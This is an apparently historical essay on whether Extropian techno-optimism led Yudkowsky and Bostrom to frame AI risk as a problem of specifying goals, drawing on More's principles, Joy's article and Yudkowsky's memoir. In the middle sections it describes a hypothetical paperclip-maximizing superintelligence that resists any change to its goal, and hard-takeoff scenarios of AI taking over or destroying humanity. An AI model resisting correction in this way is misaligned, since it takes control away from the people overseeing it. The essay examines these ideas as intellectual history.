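# Did transhumanist techno-optimism narrow AI risk to a problem of specifying goals?

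## The claim, its terms and its dates

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and unaided intelligence. During the 1990s some transhumanists looked forward to machines far more intelligent than people and wanted them to arrive quickly. Around 2001 a few of them began to warn that such a machine could destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who was then twenty-one, did most to develop the warning, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave it much of its academic form. Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in the goals that programmers would build into the machine, and a good deal of later work on AI risk started from that idea.

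Both men still expected enormous benefits from superhuman machines, and Yudkowsky still counted government regulation among the bad policies. This raises the suspicion that their outlook determined which danger they focused on, though that is hard to test. Someone who loves technology and does not want governments to slow it down would find it convenient if the danger were one that engineers could fix, such as a badly chosen goal.

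### The causal claim

The suspicion involves four steps. A techno-optimist believes that technological change is good on balance and that more technology is the best answer to its harms. He therefore dislikes the precautionary principle, the rule that a suspected serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proven the harm. When he comes to think that AI is dangerous all the same, he looks for remedies that leave developers free to carry on, such as better design. But better design only helps if the problem is in the design, so he ends up defining the danger as a defect in one system's goals.

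The last link is unusual because the choice of remedy determines how the problem is defined. To establish it, a historian would have to show that a dislike of restriction influenced the diagnosis, not only that the same person had both.

Accepting one link also does not commit someone to the next. In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, set off a public argument about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He proposed relinquishment, the deliberate decision not to develop a dangerous technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong optimist about technology, replied that autumn in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He rejected a ban, holding that the developments were inevitable, but he also called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

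"Caused" also covers more than one claim. The strongest is that the optimism produced the framing, and that Yudkowsky would have defined the danger more broadly if he had been sceptical of technology or had no quarrel with regulators. A weaker claim is that the optimism only made the framing welcome. Yudkowsky might have reached his view by thinking about how goal-seeking programs behave, and the view might then have spread among transhumanists because they could accept it without giving up anything they cared about. A third possibility is that the optimism had no effect, and anyone who accepted certain premises about how AI would develop would have ended up worrying about goals, whatever their politics.

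Each of these claims could be true of different people. The modest one is easy to overlook because it doesn't concern Yudkowsky's own reasoning, but it could explain why a community focused on one part of a larger problem. On any of these claims, a thinker's politics can explain why people took up an idea without showing that the idea is false.

### The terms

The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but the movement took shape in California in the 1980s, according to an encyclopedia entry by the anthropologist Abou Farman (Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*). Max More, a British philosophy student, and a colleague who went by Tom Morrow launched a journal and an institute under the name Extropy, which they chose as the opposite of entropy. The libertarian branch of transhumanism that formed around them is called Extropianism. Farman writes that transhumanists feared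 from the early years that social regulation would threaten technological advance. He adds that the movement was never uniform, and that the sociologist James Hughes, a former president of the World Transhumanist Association, defended a more egalitarian version. Bostrom had co-founded that association in 1998. Many transhumanists were therefore hostile to regulation, but not all were, so the causal claim should be about hostility to regulation, or at least specify which transhumanists it covers.

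The Singularity is the point at which machines or enhanced minds surpass human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable to us. The term does not imply that this future will be good or bad. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman AI whose goals are built so that it benefits people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the Institute's founding design document, also uses the phrase for the field of study. He chose it to describe the machine's behavior without specifying its inner workings, so "friendly" does not mean a copy of human friendship.

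A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability through self-improvement. Supposedly, an AI that can program well rewrites its own program, and the improved version is better at programming and improves itself again. Meanwhile it can add hardware, and its transistors already switch far faster than neurons fire. Yudkowsky had in mind a period of "days or hours". The idea matters to the causal question because if one system goes from ordinary to unstoppable that quickly, nobody has time to pass a law, build a rival machine or go to court, and the goals it started with determine the outcome. Someone who says that the optimism had no effect will rely heavily on this premise.

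### The paperclip machine and what it leaves out

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) contains the best-known illustration of a wrong goal. A well-meaning team builds a superintelligence but makes a mistake in its goal system, so its only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Without malice, it turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its aim.

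Bostrom argued that an AI built to make paperclips would resist having its goal changed, because it would judge the change by the goal it already had, and giving up that goal would lead to fewer paperclips. He found the same reasoning encouraging, since a machine that starts out friendly would not want to stop being friendly. On this reasoning, the outcome depends almost entirely on the machine's first goal. This is the goal-specification framing, the view that the main danger from AI is a system having the wrong goals, so the main remedy is to design the right ones.

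"Specification" here covers more than a programmer writing a list of rules. Yudkowsky made it a design requirement that a Friendly AI should not need instructions for every situation, and Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence itself to work out what its makers really intended. The framing places the problem inside the system. It also predates the paperclip example. Yudkowsky had already discussed an AI that, asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers), turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He thought he had first heard the story from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

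Programmers could succeed in building a machine that understands its owner perfectly and does whatever he wants, when what he wants is to rule everybody else. This is power concentration, the danger that AI lets a few people, firms or governments dominate everyone else. No amount of skill at installing goals helps against it, since a more skilful team only serves the would-be ruler better. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) described a small group that controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and sets up a stable world government based on the group's own values. A year later Bostrom counted this as one way of failing to give the machine a philanthropic goal, alongside the programmers' mistake. Grouping the two hides a difference in the remedy, because programmers who have made a mistake want to hear about it, whereas people who meant to serve only themselves have to be stopped.

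A second danger could arise without malice or malfunction. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot-run industries competing for matter, energy and space in a completely free market, driving prices so high that biological humans could no longer afford to live. Bostrom listed a similar but slower danger, in which evolutionary competition wears away the things people value. He thought the only way to avoid it might be to keep the process from starting.

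The causal claim is tempting because the two dangers outside the framing call for restrictions of the sort that libertarian transhumanists disliked. Moravec thought that governments could use taxes and coercion to keep humans comfortable on the products of robot labour, perhaps for a long while. The danger of a small group with an obedient superintelligence calls for checks on who may build it and who chooses its goals. But nobody in this circle could have been wholly unaware of the wider dangers for long, since Joy's article and Bostrom's paper were in print by 2002 and Bostrom was himself a transhumanist. The question is why some of them built a research programme on the goals of one system and gave the other dangers much less room.

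### The order of events

The dates matter because a cause has to come before its effect. Most of the dates for Yudkowsky's early papers and the Institute come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which includes references.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 1988 | More and Morrow's Extropian circle forms in California |
| 18 November 1996 | Yudkowsky writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity", which urges haste towards superintelligence |
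| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky posts "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and other mailing lists |
| April 2000 | Joy publishes his article in *Wired* |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 18 April 2001 | Yudkowsky circulates a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for comment |
| 15 June 2001 | The Institute publishes version 1.0 |
| 1 March 2002 | Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks*, first written in 2001 |
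| 2003 | Bostrom publishes the paperclip example |
| February 2004 | The Extropy Institute holds its Vital Progress Summit, from which More's proactionary principle comes |

Some of these dates are uncertain. A biography of More at Metanexus says the Extropy Institute had been building the movement since 1988, but More only moved to California that year, so 1988 probably marks the start of a circle more than an organisation. Farman's claim that the Institute dissolved before 1998 cannot be right, because it held a summit in 2004.

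Sources disagree more seriously about the Singularity Institute's original purpose. According to an old version of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders set out to accelerate AI and turned to its risks only in 2005. But the Institute's tax return for its first years, as quoted by Timelines Wiki, gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and *Creating Friendly AI* discussed the risk at length in 2001. A return for 2000 would normally have been completed in 2001, so the wording may have been written slightly after the Institute was founded. Wikipedia's date for the concern with risk is wrong, but its account may be half right about acceleration, because building the machine and making it safe were then one project. In 2003 Bostrom still concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence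 with great care and "as soon as possible", partly because it could protect humanity from other dangers such as nanotechnology in war.

Yudkowsky's framing can be dated to within about a year and a half. In January 2000 he was publishing plans for reaching the Singularity. On 1 September he marked large parts of "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete, citing the new Institute and a change in his AI strategy. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, which announced the draft of April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) recalled that he had set out in September to write "a small subpaper" on the topic. Eight months later it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to. He therefore began that work about five months after Joy's article, when a proposal to restrict the technology was already public.

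The proactionary principle came too late to have shaped *Creating Friendly AI*, which had been out for more than two and a half years when the 2004 summit met. The principle, More's alternative to the precautionary principle, puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, and it first appears in connection with that summit. The Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), dated 14 February, promised a "ProActionary Statement" against the precautionary principle and a report by President Bush's bioethics council. By May, Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) was passing on More's text to its readers. In November 2005, More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) was still asking for comments on an almost final revision. If extropian thinking about risk influenced Yudkowsky, it did so through the older attitudes that More later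 wrote up as a principle, and evidence for those has to come from before the middle of 2001.

### What the evidence could show

Comparing thinkers gives the most direct evidence on the bold claim. If some shared the optimism but saw the danger more broadly, optimism was not enough to produce the narrow framing. It was not necessary either if others without it also focused on goals. The comparison is limited because it covers only a handful of writers, who read one another.

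Yudkowsky's recollections of changing his mind are the only source that gives his reasons from the inside, but he wrote them down years afterwards, and few people remember having reached a conclusion because it suited them. *Creating Friendly AI* is closer in time to the change. Readers can check whether the dislike of regulation is a premise of its diagnosis or appears only after the diagnosis is complete, though writers leave motives out. Recorded debates also help, because opponents press a writer on points he would have left alone, and readers can see which argument he falls back on.

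Historians can place the framing within a longer political tradition, which mainly helps explain why people welcomed it. If the technical argument from a hard takeoff to a concern with goals needs no political premise, the optimism may have had no effect, although Yudkowsky could still have reached the same conclusion by another route. Later changes of position help test whether the framing, once it existed, depended on the optimism. If the optimism faded and the framing survived, something else was supporting the framing by then.

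Extropian doctrine is the weakest evidence of any one person's reasoning, but it can show how strong the distrust of restriction was before 2001 and whether that distrust extended to dangers on the scale of human extinction. If it did not, the claimed chain of influence breaks before it reaches AI.

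## What extropian doctrine said about risk and restriction

Max More wrote most of extropian doctrine and revised it in public, so readers can trace its treatment of risk from version to version. He repeatedly reissued a statement of values, the Extropian Principles, and in 2004 he added the proactionary principle, which deals with risk directly. Yudkowsky could have read the Extropian Principles before he began work on Friendly AI, but the proactionary principle came later. It is still the best text for examining the consequences of More's approach to risk, because it is his fullest account of how people should weigh dangers.

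### The Extropian Principles

In *The Extropian Principles*, Max More (1996) listed five values: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He treated optimism as a rule of conduct, by which Extropians should acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking, and should act instead of waiting for God, the State or extraterrestrials to help. He expected technology and a free market to remove limits on resources, and accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and trying to strangle human evolution.

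Someone who accepted extropian doctrine would be slow to believe any prediction of doom, including one about AI. Max More counted AI among the technologies that would speed up a change for the better, and he gave no warning about it.

Max More had two arguments against restriction. The first was based on self-ownership. He wanted people who experiment on themselves to judge the risks without the State imposing its own view of what was safe. This covers a man who swallows an untested drug, but not a programmer whose machine might kill people who never agreed to the experiment. The second was that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy and society, and that market prices carry more information than any organisation could gather. This argument does apply to AI, because a regulator would have to guess in advance which research was dangerous. More did favour "careful and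 cautious development" of powerful technologies, but he meant that developers would be cautious while continuing their work.

Two years later, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) expanded the list to seven principles and renamed some of them. More (2000) explained on the Extropians' mailing list that "boundless expansion" became "perpetual progress" because the old phrase had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake. "Dynamic optimism" became "practical optimism", to stress doing over hoping. The politics also softened. More replaced the section praising the free market with one on the "open society", which said that Extropians did not treat any economic structure as an ultimate end. He still rejected central control by experts, and he now declared that Extropians opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power".

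Extropian doctrine gave its followers a reason to fear a small group using an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else, which counts against the claim that it blinded them to power concentration. It gave them less reason to worry about the free market Moravec described, in which robot industries outbid humans for land and energy, because nobody in that market coerces anyone.

We can probably learn little more about AI from the Principles. More wrote in *Principles of Extropy* (2003) that they "do not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or policies", and he included a similar disclaimer in 1998. To find an extropian position on dangerous AI, we need a text in which an Extropian applied the Principles' values to that case.

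### More's answer to Joy

In May 2000, a month after Joy's article appeared, More argued in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that relinquishment was both unworkable and wrong. Extropian distrust of restriction therefore extended to dangers on the scale of human extinction before Yudkowsky began writing about Friendly AI.

More argued on practical grounds that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are relatively easy to detect. If careful developers alone stopped, the technology would end up with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should move faster and build defences as they went. He accepted that developers might voluntarily avoid an inherently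 dangerous method where a safer one existed.

More's moral argument started from the people who were already dying. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" and thought it unforgivable to hold back the technologies that might end it. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, which holds that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and the possible loss is infinite. Joy's version worked only if relinquishment also required little sacrifice and was likely to succeed, and More thought neither was true. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he wrote, it would not follow that it was the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Readers who think extinction is the worst possible outcome won't accept this, and no fact about AI would settle the disagreement.

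More conceded that AI itself could be dangerous. Extropians had already addressed the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", he wrote, and had to keep doing so. The wording is notable because Yudkowsky started his paper on Friendly AI only that September, but the surviving copy comes from a republication in February 2001, and More may have revised the text. He asked for more thought about ways of limiting a runaway superintelligence and for preventive measures against rogue AIs. But his preferred solution was for people to merge with the machines, absorbing each advance in computing into their bodies and organisations as it came, so that there would be no separate machine to fear.

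More was optimistic and distrusted restriction, as the causal claim requires. He accepted that the danger was real but did not conclude that the main task was to give one system the right goals. A defender of the claim can correctly reply that all of More's remedies leave developers free to carry on. The doctrine pushed him towards technical remedies in general, and something else must have made Yudkowsky choose goal design among them.

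In a February message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (2001) took a view of Joy close to More's, calling the threats in Joy's article "more or less real" and the remedies "unworkable". This is the practical half of More's case, which someone with no objection to regulation could also accept.

### The proactionary principle

The principle came out of the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit of 2004, where the speakers included Kurzweil, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, and which Minsky supported. More's first public draft drew its examples from pesticides, genetically modified crops and medicine, and it did not mention AI. It contained seven clauses:

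1. Freedom to invent is valuable to humanity, so those who propose a restriction must prove the case for it.
2. People should judge risks by the available science and not by popular perception, and should allow for common biases in reasoning.
3. Known and proven threats to health and the environment come before hypothetical ones.
4. Risks from technology deserve the same treatment as risks from nature, and the benefits of technology count in full.
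5. Decision-makers should estimate what people would lose by giving up a technology, and what the substitutes would cost and risk, including remote and indirect effects.
6. Restriction is worth considering only where harm is both significantly probable and severe. If the activity also brings benefits, the harm counts for less to the extent that people could adapt to it. Any restriction should be in proportion to the probable effects.
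7. In choosing among restrictions, risks to humans and other intelligent life come before risks to other species, and non-lethal threats to human health come, within reason, before threats to the environment alone. Immediate threats come before distant ones, more certain before less certain, and irreversible or lasting harm before passing harm. The best measure is the one with the highest expected value.

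More made six criticisms of the precautionary principle. He said its supporters always imagine the worst case for a new technology but assume that nothing terrible follows from doing without it. In his view, they also draw attention away from established dangers, especially natural ones such as infection and famine. They treat regulation as harmless, although it can slow the economy, lower living standards and so damage health. They ignore what a technology could do for people and favour nature over humanity. They portray innovators as reckless and then make them prove that their products are safe. Finally, he said the principle conflicts with the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was, whereas a precautionary ban has the effect of an injunction without a court having to order it.

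Max More knew that the precautionary principle had milder versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, covered only serious or irreversible damage and referred to cost-effective measures. He still considered all versions inadequate, but his criticisms fit the strict ones far better.

More revised his principle in July 2005. In version 1.2 he announced nine components but listed ten. Under the new ones, decision-makers were to use explicit methods, hear everyone a decision might affect, and set a date to review it. The 2004 summary had covered what to do when someone proposed a restriction, and the new one also covered the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy a technology. In November More sent the mailing list an almost final text, in which the preference for proven threats was no longer a separate rule but one item in the ranking of priorities. More (2006) explained that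 one of the methods he had in mind was to appoint a devil's advocate to prepare the case against any major decision, and complained that hardly anyone did this.

### A superintelligence with a bad goal

Suppose someone in 2004 proposes limiting research on self-improving AI because a laboratory might build a superintelligence with a goal like making paperclips. The proposal restricts invention, so its supporters have to prove their case. They can't do it by experiment, because an experiment that confirmed the danger would kill everyone. The available science consists of arguments about a machine that does not exist. The rule about science would at least rule out fears picked up from films. The rule about bias might help the proposal a little, if people tend to dismiss unprecedented dangers.

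The preference for proven threats then greatly weakens the case for caution about AI. No machine has ever wiped out a species, so the danger from AI is hypothetical and ranks below diseases such as cancer and malaria, which kill people every year. Treating natural and technological risks equally changes little, but counting benefits in full changes a lot, because a friendly superintelligence might cure those diseases. The estimate of what people would lose by waiting should also include Bostrom's point that such a system could protect them from other dangers, and the likelihood that less careful developers would go ahead anyway.

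The proposal next has to show that the harm is both severe and significantly probable. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be. At an invented probability of one per cent, with six billion people alive, the expected loss is sixty million lives, more than die in an ordinary year. But More required probability and severity separately, so a very severe harm does not make up for a low probability. He never said what level counts as significant, so the proposal might fail at one per cent. If it passes, the discount for adaptation does not help its opponents, because people cannot adapt to their own extinction.

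The final clause applies only at this stage, because More used it in 2004 to choose among restrictions that people already had reason to consider. The threat ranks lower because it is distant and uncertain, but higher because it is lethal to humans, cannot be undone, and has an expected toll of sixty million deaths. Because More gave no weights for these factors, one honest reader could rank the threat first and another could rank it last. The November revision helps the pessimist slightly, since it puts the preference for proven threats in the same list as irreversibility. The promise to revisit a decision after some years doesn't help if the machine becomes unstoppable within days.

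Friendly AI is a research project that, unlike a ban, restricts nobody, so the burden of proof does not apply to it and Extropians were free to work on it. But More also warned in 2004 that every dollar and hour spent on hypothetical dangers leaves less for established ones. Someone who followed that strictly would fund medical research instead. The doctrine therefore allowed Friendly AI but gave little reason to pursue it, and anyone who made it their life's work had to find reasons elsewhere. More himself had not been so strict. In 2000 he asked for measures against rogue AIs, although nobody had built one.

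A deeper mismatch concerns learning. More wanted people to learn by acting, and to handle bad side effects by compensation and repair. This is clearest in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, where the technology writer Kevin Kelly reduced More's list to five rules. Kelly argued that the only reliable way to assess a technology is to let people use it, because the worst problems appear only when it has spread. Early motorists worried about exploding engines, and nobody foresaw what millions of cars would do to the air and the suburbs. The argument is good for cars, but it assumes that somebody survives the first mistake and can correct it. Bostrom had already written in 2002 that existential risks have features that make ordinary risk management ineffective.

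Yudkowsky made the same objection to More directly, replying on the list less than six hours after More posted the November text. He wrote that the principle was right for medicines. Humanity survives fifty-five million deaths a year, so it makes sense to accept some deaths from side effects to save more lives, and he thought the precautionary principle killed many more people, only silently. Extinction was different because it must not happen even once. The proactionary principle, he wrote, is "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt". He also criticized his own earlier work, saying that he had written a careful analysis of risks and benefits for *Creating Friendly AI* and only afterwards understood that such an analysis does not make anyone safer.

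By 2005, Yudkowsky shared the extropian view of drug regulation but rejected the principle for the danger he cared about most. The message is weaker evidence of his views in 2001, because in it he describes changing his mind after the document was written.

### What the principle leaves open

In *Knowing and acting* (2013), J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle of the University of North Texas examined whether the precautionary and proactionary principles really conflict. They compared the texts and applied them to hydraulic fracturing, the injection of fluid into rock to release oil and gas. They concluded that the principles occupy regions of one continuum, which runs according to how much people should know before they act. Many defenders of precaution also count the risks of doing nothing, so their principle would not stop every innovation, although More had made it look that way. More's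 own principle is not a licence for recklessness either, because it allowed restriction for harms that are probable and severe. Officials who started from either principle could arrive at much the same policy.

Holbrook and Briggle also argued that neither principle is a procedure for turning facts into decisions. An environmentalist who thinks the worst outcome of fracking is polluted water and an investor who thinks it is a poor return can both call themselves precautionary. On what they call the cynical reading, people choose a policy first and then use the principle to make it look impartial. They preferred a hopeful reading, in which the principles help people argue openly about values. They advised officials to ask who should reduce the uncertainty, who would suffer the harm and who would repair it, instead of who bears the burden of proof. If a superintelligence caused the harm, everyone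 would suffer it and nobody could repair it, so these questions would have been far more awkward for an AI developer than any in More's list.

If they are right, we can learn from doctrine only which conclusions were open to believers. An Extropian in 2000 could think superhuman AI dangerous and look for technical safeguards, as More did, without giving up his principles. He could also ignore the subject and work on ageing. He could hardly support a worldwide halt enforced by governments. But a person may hold a principle and reach his views on AI by some other route, or quote the principle because it supports what he already thinks. We can't tell from More's texts which of these happened in a particular case.

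A person can favour technological risk without disliking the state. Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, adopted More's principle without its libertarian politics. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he said that the principle should govern innovation in general, with precaution as a side constraint and the burden of proof on those who invoke precaution. He also wanted a strong government to run the system. He traced this kind of government in America through the Progressive movement, the New Deal and the Great Society, when the federal government regulated business and experimented with social policy. According to Holbrook and Briggle, Fuller's welfare state would reward citizens for taking risks, protect them when the risks went wrong, and keep corporations from setting the terms.

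The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was not a libertarian either, and he used the principle to argue for speed. In *The Ethics of Creating Transformative Technologies* (2009), he granted that a peaceful world with a benevolent central committee would almost surely manage technology very differently, but in the actual world many uncoordinated groups were developing powerful technologies, some of them for war. He saw a strong though not unassailable case for developing beneficial versions quickly, before somebody used harmful ones to destroy the species. He also described an extreme form of the argument, in which people soon build benevolent AIs to manage technology for them. That plan depends heavily on giving the AIs good goals, so the principle can lead to something like Yudkowsky's project if one assumes that a race is already under way.

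Fuller, by contrast, called Bostrom's fear of superintelligence "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), because Bostrom treated risk as a threat and not as an opportunity. He thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, and he admired the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn for planning what the survivors might gain. He also asked why Bostrom kept humans and machines apart when they might merge, much as More had asked about Joy. Fuller's case assumes that some people would survive, which is the point in dispute, and he gave little argument for it. But he fully shared the proactionary attitude, though not the hostility to government, and that attitude led him to dismiss the danger from a machine's goals.

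## Yudkowsky's memoir of the turn, checked against his early papers

Like Fuller, the young Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to fear a superintelligence. He described how he changed his mind in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in September 2008. The website Read the Sequences collects them under the title *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* and introduces them as an illustration of irrational belief from the author's own history. He used his own mistakes to teach good reasoning, and he calls his younger selves Eliezer1997 or Eliezer2000, as if they were other people.

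### Nanotechnology as a goal and then as a threat

Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that he read *A Step Farther Out*, by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, when he was nine. Pournelle was answering Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, who had warned of famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky's father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. The young Yudkowsky came to see history as a conflict between the scientists and engineers who had raised everybody's standard of living and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth.

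He also despised moderates. If someone told him technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed the speaker wanted easy applause or was secretly trying to regulate the technology out of existence. This made it harder for him to change course later, because any retreat from pressing ahead felt like joining the moderates.

In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, Yudkowsky writes that in 1996 he "just wanted a mind that would actually be able to build nanotechnology", meaning machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. In 1997 or 1998, he joined a debate about whether nanotechnology would favour attackers over defenders. Some fellow enthusiasts thought defence would be easy and talked of unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He didn't believe people would manage to secure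 programmable matter when they could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit.

By the end of the debate, Yudkowsky had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk. Until then he had thought that individual lives could be lost, but not the future itself. He remembers blaming himself at once for being too attached to the benefits of the technology and for flinching from the thought of extinction. But he did not re-examine the conclusions he had reached earlier. He had already been planning to go full steam ahead on AI, and he now decided to do so for a different reason, so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology.

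The dates support him on this. "Staring into the Singularity" urged haste in November 1996, at least a few weeks and perhaps two years before the debate. In the meantime, nanotechnology had changed from something a superintelligence would build to something it had to arrive before, but his plan stayed the same, so his reasoning about nanotechnology probably had little influence on it. The race argument could still be sound, since Bostrom made a similar one in 2003, but it is poor evidence of why Yudkowsky was in a hurry.

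The debate also shows that enthusiasm for technology can't fully explain why he missed the danger of AI. By 1998 he accepted that one technology he had looked forward to could kill everybody, but he still thought AI was the exception because of a theory about morality.

### Why he thought a superintelligence would be good

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument he used in 1997. Nobody knows whether life has any meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning and *V* the value of an act if it does. The expected value of any act is then

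*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0.

Yudkowsky argued that if life has no meaning, every act has a value of zero. That possibility therefore never affects a comparison between two acts, and we may as well act as if life has meaning. Humans have argued for 2,500 years about what the meaning is, so he thought the sensible thing was to build a mind clever enough to find out. He also had a reply to anyone who said that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. Either the critic thought that wiping out humanity was right, or the critic thought that nothing was right and so had no grounds for objecting.

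The argument has several flaws, and Yudkowsky points out two of the worst. It works equally well if every outcome is worth a hundred, so a world where everything is equally meaningful drops out of the calculation too. He had also assumed that "right" means whatever would compel any mind to act, so a machine that discovered what was right would automatically do it. He answered the standard objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic by saying that similar reasoning could prove that nothing exists. He grouped morality with consciousness and existence as problems too hard for humans, which became one more reason to build the superintelligence.

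Yudkowsky had explained where the mistake came from in December 2004, four years before the memoir, while arguing on the SL4 mailing list about how to present AI to investors. He wrote that his parents and "a number of annoying other people" used to repeat that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or benevolence. He thought this was false of humans, and he wrote that defending himself against it had set him up to be wrong about machines. He added that people on the Extropians list had "bugged" him about the inevitable benevolence of superintelligences, but that he would have been mistaken even without them.

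If he remembered this correctly, at least some readers of the main extropian mailing list were challenging his complacency while he defended it. That counts against the view that he absorbed that complacency from extropian culture. We have only his word for this, but he mentioned it in passing while arguing about something else, so he had less reason to shape it into a lesson.

Optimism could still have protected the belief once he had it, since the argument supported what he already wanted to do. He admits that he wasn't much interested in refuting it and never examined it as harshly as other people's positions. Yet he denies that technophilia was his "ultimate flaw", because it could not have led him astray if he had held a higher standard of rigour. This doesn't rule out technophilia as a cause, since a bias can contribute to a mistake that more rigour would have prevented.

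### The backup morality

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how Yudkowsky began to doubt the belief in 2000 over a point that seemed minor to him. He had reasoned that if a superintelligence would simply do what was right, nobody on Earth had a justified conflict of interest over building one. This mattered to him because he couldn't bear the idea of his own side building it first and seizing the benefits. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life were meaningless.

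Yudkowsky had an easy reply, that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But he reasoned further that people who would rather live even if life has no meaning would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish, so there was a conflict of interest after all. In his formula, the second term is not zero for them. Suppose *p* is 0.9, and in the remaining tenth of cases the machine finds nothing worth doing and kills everyone for their atoms. These people would count that tenth as a loss and prefer a machine with instructions for it.

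Yudkowsky thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably not want to die in a meaningless universe. It seemed wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this. So Yudkowsky asked how one would specify a fallback morality and write it into an AI. He says this was the first time he had thought technically about giving a machine a morality, without relying on some mysterious essence of rightness.

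Yudkowsky began thinking about goals, then, because he worried that people would have good reason to fight over the first superintelligence. That worry comes close to the problem of power concentration, which the goal-specification framing is supposed to have neglected. He tried to remove the conflict by improving the design until nobody had anything to object to. Among the rules he credits with keeping him at this stage from supposing that an AI needs only One Great Moral Principle is that it is "wiser to think technologically than politically". The same habit could easily lead someone to answer a question about who controls a machine by explaining how to build it. Extropians had this habit, but so do plenty of engineers who have no objection to regulation.

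Yudkowsky's writing at the time agrees with the memoir on the order of events and roughly on the date. When the doubt struck him, Atkins was already paying for the Institute, which opened in late July 2000, and Yudkowsky began his "small subpaper" on Friendly AI that September. The doubt therefore probably came in the weeks between. The word "small" also fits his memory of having taken the problem for a minor flaw, and he used it in April 2001, years before he wrote lessons about the value of perfectionism.

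The memoir fits his 2001 writing less well. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". But he opened the design document he published that year by asking whether an AI would be benevolent or malevolent, "safe or uncaring", and he described a machine that dismantles the solar system to settle the Riemann Hypothesis. A reader in June 2001 would have taken this as a warning about a real danger.

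He may have sounded more worried in print than he was. In 2008 he may also have exaggerated his slowness, since that was the fault he wanted to illustrate. The document is better evidence of what he argued in 2001, but only he could know how likely he privately thought it was.

### The end of the old belief

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky gave up the old belief entirely while he was trying to write a science-fiction story. In 2002 he had drafted a chapter comparing human intelligence with natural selection, the blind process that produced it. The story involved a physical effect that forced a certain outcome, along with whatever had to happen first to bring it about. The effect did not think and had not evolved, but like brains and evolution, it pushed the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

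An optimization process steers towards whatever outcome its utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, puts at the top, whether or not that outcome is right. When Yudkowsky looked at his 1997 design this way, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He was embarrassed to have missed this for six years.

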